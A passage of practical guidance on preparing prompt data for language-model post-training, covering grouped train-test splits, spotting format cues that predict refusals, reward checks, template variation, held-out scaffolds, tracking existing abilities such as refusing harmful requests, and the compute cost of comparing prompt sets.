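After removing copies, the developer should group prompts that share a source or an underlying problem and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. A random split can put related prompts on both sides. If 80% of prompts go to training and a test prompt has one near copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in training. With three near copies, the chance that at least one is in training rises to 99%. The developer also needs a separate validation set for choosing checkpoints, because choosing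 them on the test set would inflate the test score.

To find format cues, the developer can count how often each format leads to each kind of response within a source, then check whether the same format leads to different responses in other sources. An untested suggestion is to train a simple classifier to predict refusals from line breaks, opening words and markup alone. If it succeeds, the language model could learn the same shortcut. Rebalancing the data can weaken such a link, as in Murray and colleagues' experiments. In reinforcement learning, the developer should check rewards the same way. If every prompt with tools rewards completing the task and every harmful request comes without tools, the presence of tools predicts that refusing will earn nothing.

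**Varying templates.** Each GRPO group should use a single template, and the reward should account for that template's format, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA had a language model paraphrase the science prompts and write versions in several formats, then used a judge to check that each version kept the original meaning. This check matters because a paraphrase can change the correct answer. The developer should also hold a few templates out of training for the test.

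The developer should hold out whole settings as well as whole families of tasks. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA added a training stage on software data before instruction tuning and compared the results with and without it. In one familiar scaffold, the share of software issues resolved rose only from 71.3% to 71.9%. In five other scaffolds, it rose by an average of 8.6 points. A developer who had tested only the familiar scaffold would have concluded that the stage did almost nothing for these issues. Recorded agent work from many scaffolds made up only a tenth of the added data, so the comparison doesn't show that varied scaffolds caused the gain.

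**Tracking old abilities.** Before training starts, the developer should measure abilities that the prompts leave out, including reading comprehension, tool use, admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests when tools are available. If one later declines and the grader can still read the answers, replay data often restores it. NVIDIA used a similar safeguard when it distilled its specialists. For prompts that no specialist covered, the teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model, which corrects the student only when the student drifts from that model.

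Comparing prompt sets by training on them takes by far the most compute of any part of this work. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs used eight GPUs for about three days with the smaller model and seven days with the larger, or roughly 580 and 1,340 GPU hours. Comparing two prompt sets with three random seeds each would take about 8,000 GPU hours with the larger model. Ai2 saved compute in its mixture experiments by using at most 200,000 examples per run instead of the final 2.3 million, though the mixture that works best at that size may not be the best at full size. Counting duplicates, templates and sources takes very little compute, so it makes sense to do that first and use training runs only for choices that can't be settled from the counts.
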